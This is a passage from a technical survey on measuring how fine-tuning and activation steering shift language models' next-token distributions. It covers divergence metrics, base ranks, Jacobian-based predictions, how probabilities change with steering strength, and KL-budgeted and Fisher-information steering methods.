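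Top-k overlap extends the comparison to the k most probable tokens of each model:

overlap = (number of tokens in both top-k sets) / k

In the example it is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2, because A and B swap places in the top two. *Sparse but Critical* uses this jump to tell whether RLVR reorders tokens the base model already ranked highly or brings in new ones. Larger values of k are harder to interpret, because when a model is nearly certain of one token, the tokens ranked second to tenth have almost no probability, and their order can change a lot with almost no effect on what the model writes.

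The base rank is the place of the changed model's chosen token in the base model's ordering. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Outside the Policy*, write it out for a token y as

rank(y) = 1 + (number of tokens with a higher base logit than y)

B has a base rank of 2. Under this definition, two tokens tied for first place both have rank 1, and 16-bit rounding can produce such ties. The rank doesn't show how far a token was behind the top token, so it also helps to record its base probability, here 0.20. The Qwen Pilot Team, for instance, counted how often the fine-tuned model's top token had a base probability below 0.01.

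Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(P) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy change is the changed model's entropy minus the base model's. In the example, entropy falls only 0.021 nats, from 0.802 to 0.781, even though the most likely token is different. If A and B had swapped probabilities, the entropy change would be zero. The measure is useful for detecting when a model becomes more or less confident in the same choice, which ranks miss. Raising A from 0.70 to 0.95 and shrinking B and C in proportion would cut the entropy to 0.23 without altering any rank.

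### Sorting positions by rank

The best-known use of the base rank comes from December 2023, when Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, wanted to know how much of a pretrained model's behaviour changes when developers turn it into a chat assistant. They had the chat model answer questions by greedy decoding, then ran the pretrained model over the answers and found the base rank of each token. They sorted the positions into three groups:

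- Unshifted: the token has a base rank of 1, so both models have the same top token.
- Marginal: the base rank is 2 or 3. Lin and colleagues reasoned that the pretrained model could still easily sample such a token.
- Shifted: the base rank is above 3, which they took as a sign that training had changed the prediction substantially.

The position in the three-token example is marginal. The choice of boundary matters a good deal, since across 1,000 of Lin and colleagues' test questions, 22.3% of tokens had a base rank other than 1, but only 7.8% had a base rank above 3.

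Later researchers have applied the method to other kinds of training. *Nudging* (2024) defines an "alignment-related" position, meaning one affected by chat training, as one with a rank above 3. *ADEPT* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the three groups to check how strongly further pretraining on medical or mathematical text disturbs a model. *Think Outside the Policy* applies them to RLVR.

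The groups are easy to compute and explain, but ranks are a crude guide to probability. If the base model gives its top token a probability of 0.999, the second-ranked token has at most 0.001, yet the method still labels it marginal. At the start of a sentence, where dozens of words might fit, the sixth-ranked token might have a probability of 0.06 and the top token 0.09. The method counts that position as shifted, though the models may hardly differ.

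The decoding rule also affects the ranks. Lin and colleagues used greedy text, so every token was the chat model's first choice. Huang and colleagues rank whatever token the fine-tuned model generated, and a sampled token may not be its first choice. In the three-token example, 30% of tokens sampled from the base model itself would have rank 2 or 3 and so count as marginal, even though the model hasn't changed. One correction is to apply the same sorting to text sampled from the base model and use the result as a control. Another, used by Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, is to find the token's rank in both models and take the difference, which is zero if the models are the same.

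Even with the same definitions, the percentages in these papers aren't directly comparable, because the papers measure them on different text. Numbers, punctuation and the ends of words are nearly always unshifted, so a response full of equations will look less changed than a conversational one.

### From positions to a summary

Replaying a few hundred responses produces hundreds of thousands of values for each measure. Their mean can be the same for very different changes. For example, one change might alter 20 out of 1,000 positions exactly as in the three-token example and leave the other 980 alone, while another makes a tiny difference at every position.

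| KL(base‖changed) over 1,000 positions | 20 positions changed | All positions slightly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0085 | 0.0085 |
| Median | 0 | 0.0085 |
| 99th percentile | 0.423 | 0.0085 |
| Share of positions above 0.1 | 2% | 0% |

Experimenters still need the mean to estimate the divergence over whole sampled responses, which here is 8.5 nats for both changes. But the mean can't distinguish 20 switched words from a small shift at every position. The median, the upper percentiles and the share of positions above a threshold can. Divergences range over many orders of magnitude, so a histogram needs a logarithmic scale to show both the bulk of the positions and the few extreme ones.

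There is no standard threshold. *Sparse but Critical* mostly treats a JS divergence above 0.1 as high, and the three-token change only just exceeds that, at 0.107. In the paper's experiments that replace one model's token with the other's wherever the divergence passes a threshold, the threshold ranges from 0.002 to 0.1, depending on the models and the problems. A curve showing the share of positions above every possible threshold avoids the need to choose one, though the part of the curve below the noise floor is not informative.

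The position of the differences within a response is also informative. Lin and colleagues averaged KL, base rank and base probability at each token position, counting from the start of the answer, and found that the differences shrank as the answer went on. This works well for openings such as "Thank you for asking", but an average at position 800 describes only the long answers, because the short ones have already ended. The Qwen Pilot Team and Huang and colleagues instead divided each token's position by the length of its response, which aligns the endings as well as the beginnings. Huang and colleagues then sorted the tokens into 100 bins. In a response of 6,000 tokens, the first bin holds 60 tokens, enough to hide a change in the opening word. Plotting the first few dozen tokens separately solves this problem.

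When responses differ in length, the disagreement rate also depends on whether it is averaged over tokens or over responses. If 10 of 100 tokens are disagreement positions in one response and 9 of 900 in another, the pooled rate is 1.9%, but the average of the two responses' rates is 5.5%. The pooled rate describes a typical token, while the average describes a typical response. For error bars, the independent units are the responses or the prompts, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context. Treating each token as a separate observation makes the result look more certain than it is.

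Researchers who need only an overall distance between models can compare the log-probabilities of whole texts instead of the predictions at each position. They give every model the same large collection of texts and record the log-probability it assigns to each one. The list of these values is the model's log-likelihood vector. If two models are similar and the texts resemble what they would write, half the variance of the differences between their vectors' entries approximates the KL divergence between the models. The method stores only one number per text for each model and works even when the models' tokenizers differ. Researchers have used it to place checkpoints from a training run, compressed copies and fine-tuned versions on one scale of KL divergence. Log-likelihood vectors don't show which tokens changed, so a model that differs from the base model at 20 words and one that differs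 slightly everywhere may be the same distance from it.

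## How a steering vector changes next-token predictions

A vector added at the last layer has only the final rescaling, or normalization, and the unembedding matrix W left to pass through. Leaving the normalization aside for now, the steered logits are

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

The first term is the base model's logits, so the logit difference is αWv. Each token's logit changes by α times the dot product of the steering vector with that token's row of W. This dot product doesn't depend on the text, so the logit differences in a replay would be the same at every position. The probabilities would still change by different amounts, because softmax combines the shift with the base model's logits at each position. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) derives the KL divergence from the same shift, which is useful for capping the divergence.

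At layers close to the output, αWv is still a fair approximation of the change in logits. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering at these layers works if Wv gives high weight to the target token, and has unpredictable effects if Wv gives high weight to unrelated tokens. At earlier layers, the approximation fails. The logit lens, which some researchers use to predict which layers are good to steer, also fails there. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that the model has not yet rotated its early representations into the coordinates that W uses.

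### From an earlier layer to the logits

A vector added at an earlier layer reaches the output by two routes. The residual stream carries αv forward unchanged, because later layers only add to the stream. But those layers also compute on the altered stream, so what they add is different too. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the steered logits as

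W · N(h + αv + R(α))

where N is the final normalization, h is the residual stream at the steered layer and R(α) is everything that the later layers contribute.

R(α) has no simple formula, but for a small α it changes almost in proportion to α. The usual first-order account therefore replaces all the later layers with a table of sensitivities, the Jacobian J. It has a row for each token and a column for each entry of the residual stream, and each cell gives the rate at which that token's logit changes as that entry changes. The logit difference is then approximately

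αJv

*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) sets up the calculation this way and adds second-order terms for the curvature that J misses. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that the terms left out of the linear approximation grow with the square of the shift. Doubling α therefore doubles the predicted effect but roughly quadruples the error.

The Jacobian also depends on the text, so the same vector can have different effects at different positions. Researchers can average the Jacobian to get one prediction per vector. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a 2026 interpretability method, uses such an average. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) defines it as the average effect, over many prompts, of a change at one position on the final layer at that position and all later ones. Combining this average with the unembedding matrix gives, for each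 token, the direction at the chosen layer that most favours it.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests these predictions in 19 models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. The experiment steered each model towards 300 words in turn, just past its middle layer, and scored 1,500 candidate words each time. In 18 of the models, 92% to 100% of the steered words became the most probable candidate. In Qwen3-8B, only 52% did at that depth, but 98.7% did when the steering was nearer the output. The averaged Jacobian also predicted the changes in the other words' log-probabilities, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between predicted and measured changes, against 0.01 to 0.04 when the experimenters shuffled the words.

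The rank correlation shows that the linear account predicts fairly well which words gain most. It compares only orderings, so it doesn't show whether the predicted gains are the right size. These vectors also came from the Jacobian itself, so the result may not carry over fully to a vector computed from contrasting prompts, as in CAA, which may point partly in directions where the average Jacobian predicts poorly.

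*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example of such a direction. Suppose steering along one direction has the same effect in every context, while steering along another has an equally strong effect that is positive in half of contexts and negative in the other half. Averaging the Jacobian over contexts keeps the first effect but cancels the second, so the averaged Jacobian predicts that steering along the second direction does nothing, although it would change the model's predictions in every context.

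### Where proportionality breaks down

Normalization is the main reason that effects stop growing in proportion to α. Each attention and feed-forward block typically rescales the residual stream to a fixed length before using it, so steering affects the block only by changing the stream's direction. If αv is perpendicular to h and equally long, it turns the stream by 45 degrees, and increasing α further can add at most another 45 degrees. Rescaling also shrinks the part of the stream that came from the prompt, by 29% in this case and by 76% once αv is four times as long as h.

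A single normalization can also weaken the effect of a particular steering vector. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, steering at layers 23 and 24 worked less well than steering at neighbouring layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) traces the drop in performance by training vectors to be added at successive points between layers 24 and 25. A vector added just after layer 25's input normalization largely restored performance, so the normalization was limiting the effect.

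The same αv also has a larger relative effect where the residual stream vector is shorter. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that this vector's length varies a lot between prompt positions, and that the first token is an extreme case in Llama and Qwen models. The length is nearly constant across generated tokens in most instruction-tuned models. With a fixed α, the relative size of αv therefore varies less when the experimenter steers only the response.

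Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by rotating the stream towards the steering vector while keeping its length. They tested two sizes of Gemma 2 with vectors from two methods, and had two other language models rate the output for both the intended concept and coherence. Rotation scored higher than addition in three of the four combinations of model and method, for example 0.28 against 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about the same in the fourth.

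When every position is steered, the next-token distribution approaches the same limit for every prompt as α grows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach W · N(v), because the later layers normalize their inputs and R(α) stays bounded while αv keeps growing. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports the same tendency when steering small parts of a model, with the output converging on the token distribution of the steered part.

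### How probabilities move as α grows

Suppose the text so far is "The hut was" and only three words can follow. A steering vector for gloom adds nothing to the logit of "warm", 1 to "quiet" and 2 to "grim" for each unit of α. With made-up base probabilities, softmax gives:

| α | warm | quiet | grim |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
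| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

As α increases, the probability of "grim" keeps rising and that of "warm" keeps falling, but the probability of "quiet" rises and then falls, even though steering raises its logit by the same amount at every step. A word's probability rises only while its push is larger than the average push on all the words, weighted by their current probabilities. That average keeps increasing because steering moves probability to the words with the largest pushes. The average passes the push on "quiet" at an α of about 0.97, and after that "quiet" loses more probability to "grim" than it gains from "warm".

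Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in a simplified model, which stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by an output matrix, with no layers or normalization in between. They assume that each concept is a separate set of tokens, that a context contains tokens from only one concept, and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the usual difference between two averages. Its effect on a token then depends on the token's average log-probability in contexts that show the concept minus its average in contexts that don't.

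As the steering strength α increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it, so there is a range of α where the unwanted tokens are becoming less likely while the wanted ones are still becoming more likely. Only the tokens that the vector boosts most keep rising, and their total probability eventually approaches 1.

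In this idealized setting, steering increases the model's loss (how badly it predicts its training text) by the KL divergence from the base distribution to the steered one. This increase has no term proportional to α, so it grows with α² at small strengths. For "The hut was", it would be 0.002 nats at an α of 0.1 and 0.28 nats at an α of 1. A target word's probability rises roughly in proportion to α at first, so weak steering can raise it with relatively little increase in loss. Steering always increases the loss unless the vector changes every token's logit by the same amount.

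Their experiments covered 11 models and 12 concepts, such as "evil", "joy" and "coding". For each prompt and concept, they plotted the eight tokens with the highest probability at an α of 200. As α increased, most of these tokens rose in probability and then fell, while a few kept rising. Choosing tokens this way favours those that are likely at high α, so the plots show less about how ordinary words fade. Most of the tokens that took over were related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "ecstatic" for joy. With steering at the last layer, these tokens also had the largest predicted push. With steering at intermediate layers, they generally didn't, as you would expect if later layers transform the vector.

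On a million tokens of web text, the loss rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then flattened at large strengths, where the prompt no longer affected the output. The proportion of responses that showed the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve as the strength increased. In some of the exceptions, a punctuation mark became the most probable token and the text degenerated.

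Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest searching for the steering strength α only between zero and the point where the probability collapses onto a few tokens or the output stops depending on the prompt. Their theory doesn't give that point in advance. In the theory, each token's probability also peaks at a different α in each context, so the best strength for one prompt may be too high for another.

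### When log-odds change in a straight line

The probability of "quiet" rises and then falls as α increases, but the log-odds of "grim" against "warm" (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) rises by the same amount at each step, from −1.95 at an α of 0 to 0.05 at 1 and 2.05 at 2. The increase is 2 for each unit of α because that is the difference between the pushes on the two words.

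Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that the same holds for a whole concept against its absence. They assume that an activation is a sum of concept directions that barely overlap, and that the probability of a concept is a sigmoid (S-shaped) function of how much of its direction the activation contains. Adding α times that direction then adds a constant to the log-odds, whatever the prompt says. They treat this as a change in the model's prior belief, with examples in the prompt supplying evidence:

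log-odds = aα + b + γN^(1−k)

N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt. The other four letters are constants to fit, and k lets later examples count for less than earlier ones.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and the belief that life has no meaning. The prompts contained up to 128 example answers that matched the persona. They fitted the constants at some steering strengths and used them to predict the average probability of a matching answer at the others. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measurements. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take at each strength to make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

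The held-out strengths came from the same limited range as the others, −3 to 3 for three personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two, and the relationship broke down outside that range. Steering generally worked at only one layer or a few, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. The curve was also fitted to averages over many questions. If steering raised the log-odds by 3 on two-thirds of the questions and lowered them by 3 on the rest, the average shift would still be positive and might well follow a smooth curve.

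### How much the effect varies between examples

Braun's thesis tested steering on Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 with an α of 1. It used a separate CAA vector for each of 36 behaviours and tested each vector on 500 new questions. Every question had two possible answer tokens, such as "A" and "B" or "Yes" and "No". For each question, Braun measured how much steering changed the logit gap, which is the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer.

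The gap equals the log-odds of the two answers, so under the straight-line account the effect should be the same positive number for every question. In the experiment, the effect was negative for about a third of questions, so steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the other. This proportion ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. For the six behaviours that responded best, the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15, which multiplies the odds by about 8 to 23. For the six that responded worst, the effect was negative for around half the questions, and some of the average effects were also negative.

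The method of building the vector doesn't seem to be the main reason some behaviours respond poorly to steering. Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples, and none was consistently better. Different kinds of prompt could produce vectors for the same behaviour that pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet a behaviour that responded poorly to one kind usually responded poorly to the others. Too little data doesn't explain this well either, since most vectors had nearly stopped changing after 150 training pairs and Braun used 250.

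Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would respond reliably to steering. One is how similar the activation differences are across training pairs, which Braun measured as the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the finished vector. When the differences pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way.

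The other is how well the vector separates the two kinds of example. Braun projected every training activation onto the line through the two group averages and computed

d′ = distance between the averages / typical spread within a group

If the averages are 2 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1, and about 60% of one bell-shaped group overlaps the other. Behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer. For some behaviours that were hard to steer, a trained classifier could still separate the two groups along a different direction. The model represented the difference, but the direction between the averages captured it poorly.

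Braun concludes that CAA fails where one direction can't capture how the model represents a behaviour. The evidence is a correlation across 36 behaviours, in one model and at one layer. It doesn't show that raising the agreement between pairs would make a vector more reliable. Braun's comparison of training prompts is evidence against this, because some added instructions made the pairs agree much more without clearly improving steering.

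### What happens over successive tokens

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions is largest in the first few generated tokens.

Jafari and colleagues used the entropy of the predictions to look for signs of failure. They converted it into a branching factor, exp(H), the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. In the hut example, the branching factor is 2.2 without steering, 3.0 at an α of 1 and 1.5 at an α of 3. A low value can show that the distribution has collapsed onto one word, but a high value is ambiguous because entropy also rises when steering merely makes the model less certain about everything.

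To tell the two apart, they passed the steering vector itself through the unembedding matrix, which gives a token distribution for the concept. They then measured whether steering brought the model's intermediate predictions closer to that distribution. In two runs of Gemma 2 9B steered towards Christianity, one by rotation and one by addition, the branching factor followed almost the same path over 30 tokens. Only the rotation run's predictions moved clearly towards the concept's distribution, scoring 0.22 against 0.11 for addition. They chose this pair to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how often the test works.

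A regression model trained to predict the quality scores from entropy, KL divergence and steering strength explained 47% of the variation in one judge's scores and 54% in the other's. These figures don't isolate how much entropy adds, because strength was also an input. The experiments covered only nine concepts, each with the opening "I think".

Repetition is another common failure. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion in conversations of five or ten turns. Adding the same vector at every token made the model repeat itself within a response and from one turn to the next. This is likely because the vector favours the same words at every position, and each repeated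 phrase makes another repetition more probable.

Their alternative steers a token only if its activation falls on the wrong side of a boundary between the two behaviours. One version moves the activation to a set point on the other side, and another reflects it across the boundary, which moves tokens near the boundary only slightly. Both versions produced much less repetition and kept the intended behaviour. With the constant vector and a high α, coherence also fell sharply when they steered towards compassion at layers beyond 30 in the 80-layer model.

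### Recovery during a response

Some models occasionally abandon the steered topic while the vector is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something irrelevant. They took the vectors from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many directions, each often with a recognisable meaning. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, for example, was asked to explain how to calculate probability while being steered with a vector for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation, but with a stray reference to optics.

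Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct restarted in 7.4% of its responses, and the final attempt was better than the first in 3.8% of all responses. The four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time, and no model restarted in 7,892 unsteered responses. Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths. Weak steering left little to correct, while strong steering produced repetitive text that the model couldn't recover from. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it would miss responses that returned to the question without one. The study included only one large model, so it is also unclear whether size explains the difference.

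Reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so a restart doesn't by itself show that the model detected the interference in its own activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. Active steering therefore makes the model less likely to restart and less likely to recover when it does.

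In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the corrected text alone could explain why the model then stays on topic, since each on-topic sentence makes another more likely. Across 447 recoveries, they compared the relevance of three kinds of steered text. Text with no on-topic opening scored 8.7 out of 100. Text after an on-topic opening written by the unsteered model, the same length as the corrected passage, scored 30.4. Text after a natural correction scored 54.5.

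On-topic context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, which could be a stronger cue than a generic opening, or from internal processes that the correction triggers. Some evidence supports the second explanation. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 autoencoder directions whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic responses. Setting these directions to zero cut the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random directions with similar activity did not reduce it.

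## Limiting how far steering moves the distribution

An experimenter can choose a steering strength and then measure how far the predictions moved. They can also set a limit on the KL divergence first, then find a strength or a vector that stays within it. Doing this efficiently requires a way to use the change in logits to predict the divergence.

### Predicting KL from a small change in logits

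Write δ for the list of logit differences, one per token. Averaging the log-probability differences over the base model's probabilities, and reversing the sign, gives an exact formula:

KL(base‖steered) = log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(δᵢ) − Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ

When the entries of δ are small, exp(δᵢ) is close to 1 + δᵢ + δᵢ²/2, and log(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. After substituting both, the terms proportional to δ cancel. What remains is half the variance of the logit differences under the base model's probabilities:

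KL ≈ ½ [Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ)²] = ½ δᵀCδ

C is the covariance matrix of the softmax, with pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ everywhere else. Moving the logit of a token that the model almost never produces changes the distribution very little.

In the three-token example, token B has a probability of 0.20. Raising its logit by s gives a variance of 0.20 × 0.80 × s², so the rule predicts a KL of 0.08s². For a shift of 0.5, the prediction is 0.020 and the true value is 0.022. For a shift of 2, the prediction is 0.32 and the true value is 0.42. The rule can also overestimate the KL. Raising the logit of A, which already has a probability of 0.70, by 2 gives a prediction of 0.42 and a true value of 0.30.

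### From a KL budget to a steering strength

For small α, steering changes each token's logit by roughly α times a fixed push, so the KL divergence is about ½α² times the variance of the pushes. Setting this equal to a budget ε gives the largest allowed strength:

α_max = √(2ε / variance of the pushes)

If the push is 1 on B and 0 on the other tokens, a budget of 0.001 nats allows an α of 0.11.

*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* uses a budget of this kind to shorten the reasoning that models write before they answer. For each of 50 problems, the experimenters ran the model on its own long-winded reasoning and on a concise version written by GPT-4o. The steering vector is the difference between the two versions' activations at the final token, averaged over the problems.

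To choose α, they replaced the approximation with an upper bound. Whatever the probabilities are, δᵀCδ is never more than half the sum of the squared logit differences, so

KL ≤ ¼ Σᵢ δᵢ²

If a is the square root of the sum of the squared pushes, the bound gives α_max = 2√ε / a. In the example above, α_max is 0.063 instead of 0.11. The gap can be far larger in a real vocabulary, because the bound weights every token equally. If steering moved each of 150,000 logits up or down by 0.1, the bound on the KL would be 375 nats, while the variance rule would predict at most 0.005.

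The method also estimates how quickly the pushes change as α grows, and reduces the strength accordingly. The cap still doesn't hold for certain at every token, because the experimenters estimated a as the median over 50 activations, so about half of those contexts were more sensitive to steering than the formula assumes. The bound is loose, which leaves some room for this extra sensitivity.

With a budget of 0.001 nats, the average response of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 500 competition mathematics problems fell from 3,984 tokens to 1,543. Accuracy was 88.8% before and 89.0% after, a difference of one problem. QwQ-32B's average response to the same problems fell from 4,508 tokens to 2,222, also without a loss of accuracy. In a sweep of steering strengths on the 7B model, the strength that the formula had picked was close to the point where accuracy began to fall. This single sweep on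 one model doesn't show that 0.001 would suit another behaviour. Someone who uses a budget still has to choose a value, but for ε instead of α.

A cap of 0.001 nats is no larger than the noise Thinking Machines Lab measured between mismatched software, so checking that a steered model stays within the cap requires matched set-ups.

### Choosing the strength at each token

The effect of a given α varies between positions, so a strength that stays within the budget on average may exceed it at some tokens. One solution is to choose α separately for each token. Suppose the push is again 1 on token B alone, the candidate strengths are 0.5, 1 and 2, and the budget is 0.1 nats per token.

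| Base probability of B | KL at α = 0.5 | KL at α = 1 | KL at α = 2 | Strength chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.120 | 0.434 | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.022 | 0.095 | 0.423 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.042 | 2 |

The budget allows the strongest steering where the base model gives B the lowest probability. In the last row, B's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.07. A budget on KL(base‖steered) therefore does little to stop steering from introducing tokens the base model rarely produces.

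Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) introduced the idea of adjusting steering strength during generation in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*. They steered a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model towards other languages, safer or less safe answers, and formal or informal style. Steering only the first token often failed. For example, when asked in English for two types of desert, the model steered towards Italian began with "Due", the Italian for "two", but continued in English as "Due to the arid climate". A constant strength worked better, but high values produced nonsensical strings of Italian words. Reducing the strength steadily over the response kept most of the effect and made the text more fluent.

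The best setting still depended on the property, so Scalena and colleagues proposed adjusting the strength at each token based on how much the steering vector changes the prediction there. They report that this kept the steering effective, even for two properties at once, with little loss of fluency.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, simplified the method. From a list of candidate strengths, they take the largest one that keeps KL(base‖steered) under a threshold, as in the table above. Their formula has a separate strength for each token, but they seem to have chosen the strength once per task, because their timings include a single 130-millisecond probing phase and no measurable delay during generation. Steering raised Qwen3-8B's average score on four simulated agent tasks, such as household chores and online shopping, from 30.63 to 36.32. The system also builds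 a new vector for each task from similar past tasks, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of the KL limit alone.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) sets a single limit on steering over the whole generation in diffusion language models, which revise a text over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. The constraint is ½Σcₜαₜ² ≤ B, where αₜ is the steering strength at step t and cₜ measures how much KL divergence a given strength adds at that step. Steering can therefore be stronger at steps where cₜ is smaller.

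### Measuring distance with the Fisher information

A different vector might produce the same change in behaviour with a smaller KL divergence. Comparing vectors requires measuring how far each one moves the predictions, and a vector's length is a poor measure of this.

A vector u added at the last layer changes the logits by Wu, with W the unembedding matrix, so the variance rule gives

KL ≈ ½ uᵀHu, with H = WᵀCW

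The matrix H is the Fisher information of the softmax and is unrelated to the entropy H(P). It is large along directions that change the relative logits of plausible next tokens, so two vectors of equal length can have very different effects on the distribution.

MISVO, the method in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, searches for a separate steering vector at each position of a response, applied just before the unembedding matrix. In each round, it samples responses, scores them with a reward model, and adjusts the vectors to increase the score minus a penalty proportional to ½uᵀHu.

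On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, MISVO reached an average reward of 9.60, and the KL divergence summed over each response averaged 47.5 nats. The same search without the penalty reached 9.31 with 162.2 nats. Penalizing the length of the vectors instead held the divergence to 0.92 nats, but the reward was only 8.39. Sampling 256 responses from the unsteered base model and keeping the best one gave a reward of 8.89.

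The same reward model guided the search and judged the result, so the scores may overstate the improvement. MISVO's steering is comparatively gentle, but the responses had at most 512 tokens, so its 47.5 nats is still at least 0.09 nats per token, about 90 times the budget for shortening reasoning. The experimenters measured the 47.5 nats only on text from the base model.

Most steering happens at earlier layers. Let J now be the Jacobian from the steered layer to the final layer's vector, one step short of the logits. A vector u added at the earlier layer becomes roughly Ju at the final layer, so the cost is

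KL ≈ ½ uᵀGu, with G = JᵀHJ

Mathematicians call G the pullback of H because it carries a measure of distance at the output back to an earlier layer. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated G for GPT-2 Small and approximated it for two 8-billion-parameter models. By their measure, typically only 18 to 131 out of 768 directions had much effect on the predictions in GPT-2 Small, depending on the layer, and only 3 to 6 out of 4,096 in the larger models.

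### The least disruptive direction

Finding the best vector also requires a measure of the intended effect. Wang and colleagues use a linear probe, a vector β whose dot product with the final layer's vector scores a concept, such as whether the next verb is in the past tense. At the steered layer, that score rises fastest along q = Jᵀβ, and adding u raises it by about q·u. The least disruptive vector is the one that raises the score by a chosen amount ρ with the smallest KL:

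u = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

For example, suppose the residual stream has two directions and the concept score rises equally along both, so q = (1, 1). Moving along the second direction produces nine times as much KL as moving the same distance along the first, so G is diagonal with entries 1 and 9. To raise the score by 0.2, steering along q itself uses u = (0.1, 0.1) and produces a KL of 0.050 nats. The formula gives u = (0.18, 0.02), which raises the score by the same amount but produces only 0.018 nats, because most of the movement is along the first direction.

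Computing the steering vector as a difference of means, as in CAA, does not use G or q. If the examples with and without the behaviour also differ along a direction in which a small step moves the distribution a lot, the vector includes that difference, whether or not it helps produce the behaviour.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, worked out the theory for the final layer, where G is H. They point out that a probe is a rule for scoring activations, so adding the probe to an activation isn't necessarily the best way to raise the score. Their alternative, dual steering, adds the probe to the average of the rows of W, weighted by the next-token probabilities, which is another way to describe the same prediction. In practice, this means taking many small steps along H⁻¹β and recalculating H each time.

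Park and colleagues prove that this path has the lowest KL(base‖steered) for any given probe score. It also disturbs unrelated predictions least if the distribution splits cleanly into the concept and everything else, and the probe stays accurate on all the steered activations. After "He is my", for example, steering from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. Park and colleagues call the requirement on the probe's accuracy stringent.

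They compared dual steering with adding the same vector directly, using Gemma 3 4B and a model that matches images to text. In a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and", steering was meant to change the predicted word from "maintain" to "maintains". Direct addition first moved much of the probability to the unrelated word "to", whereas dual steering moved it straight to the intended verb forms. Across the concepts they tested, dual steering generally preserved unrelated predictions better. But when the vector was a plain difference of means, direct addition also often kept the divergence in unrelated predictions low, though it could still reorder the tokens.

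Wang and colleagues tested their formula at earlier layers on changing verbs to the third person, past tense and "-ing" forms. They adjusted every method until it gave the target form the same probability in the same context, then measured the KL divergence over the tokens unrelated to the concept. They call this off-target KL, a name that usually refers to KL on unrelated prompts. The table shows the median, over cases, of how many times larger it was for each alternative than for their formula. The figures for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers.

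| Alternative method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd (a vector from a single pair of prompts) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI (vectors added to individual attention heads) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
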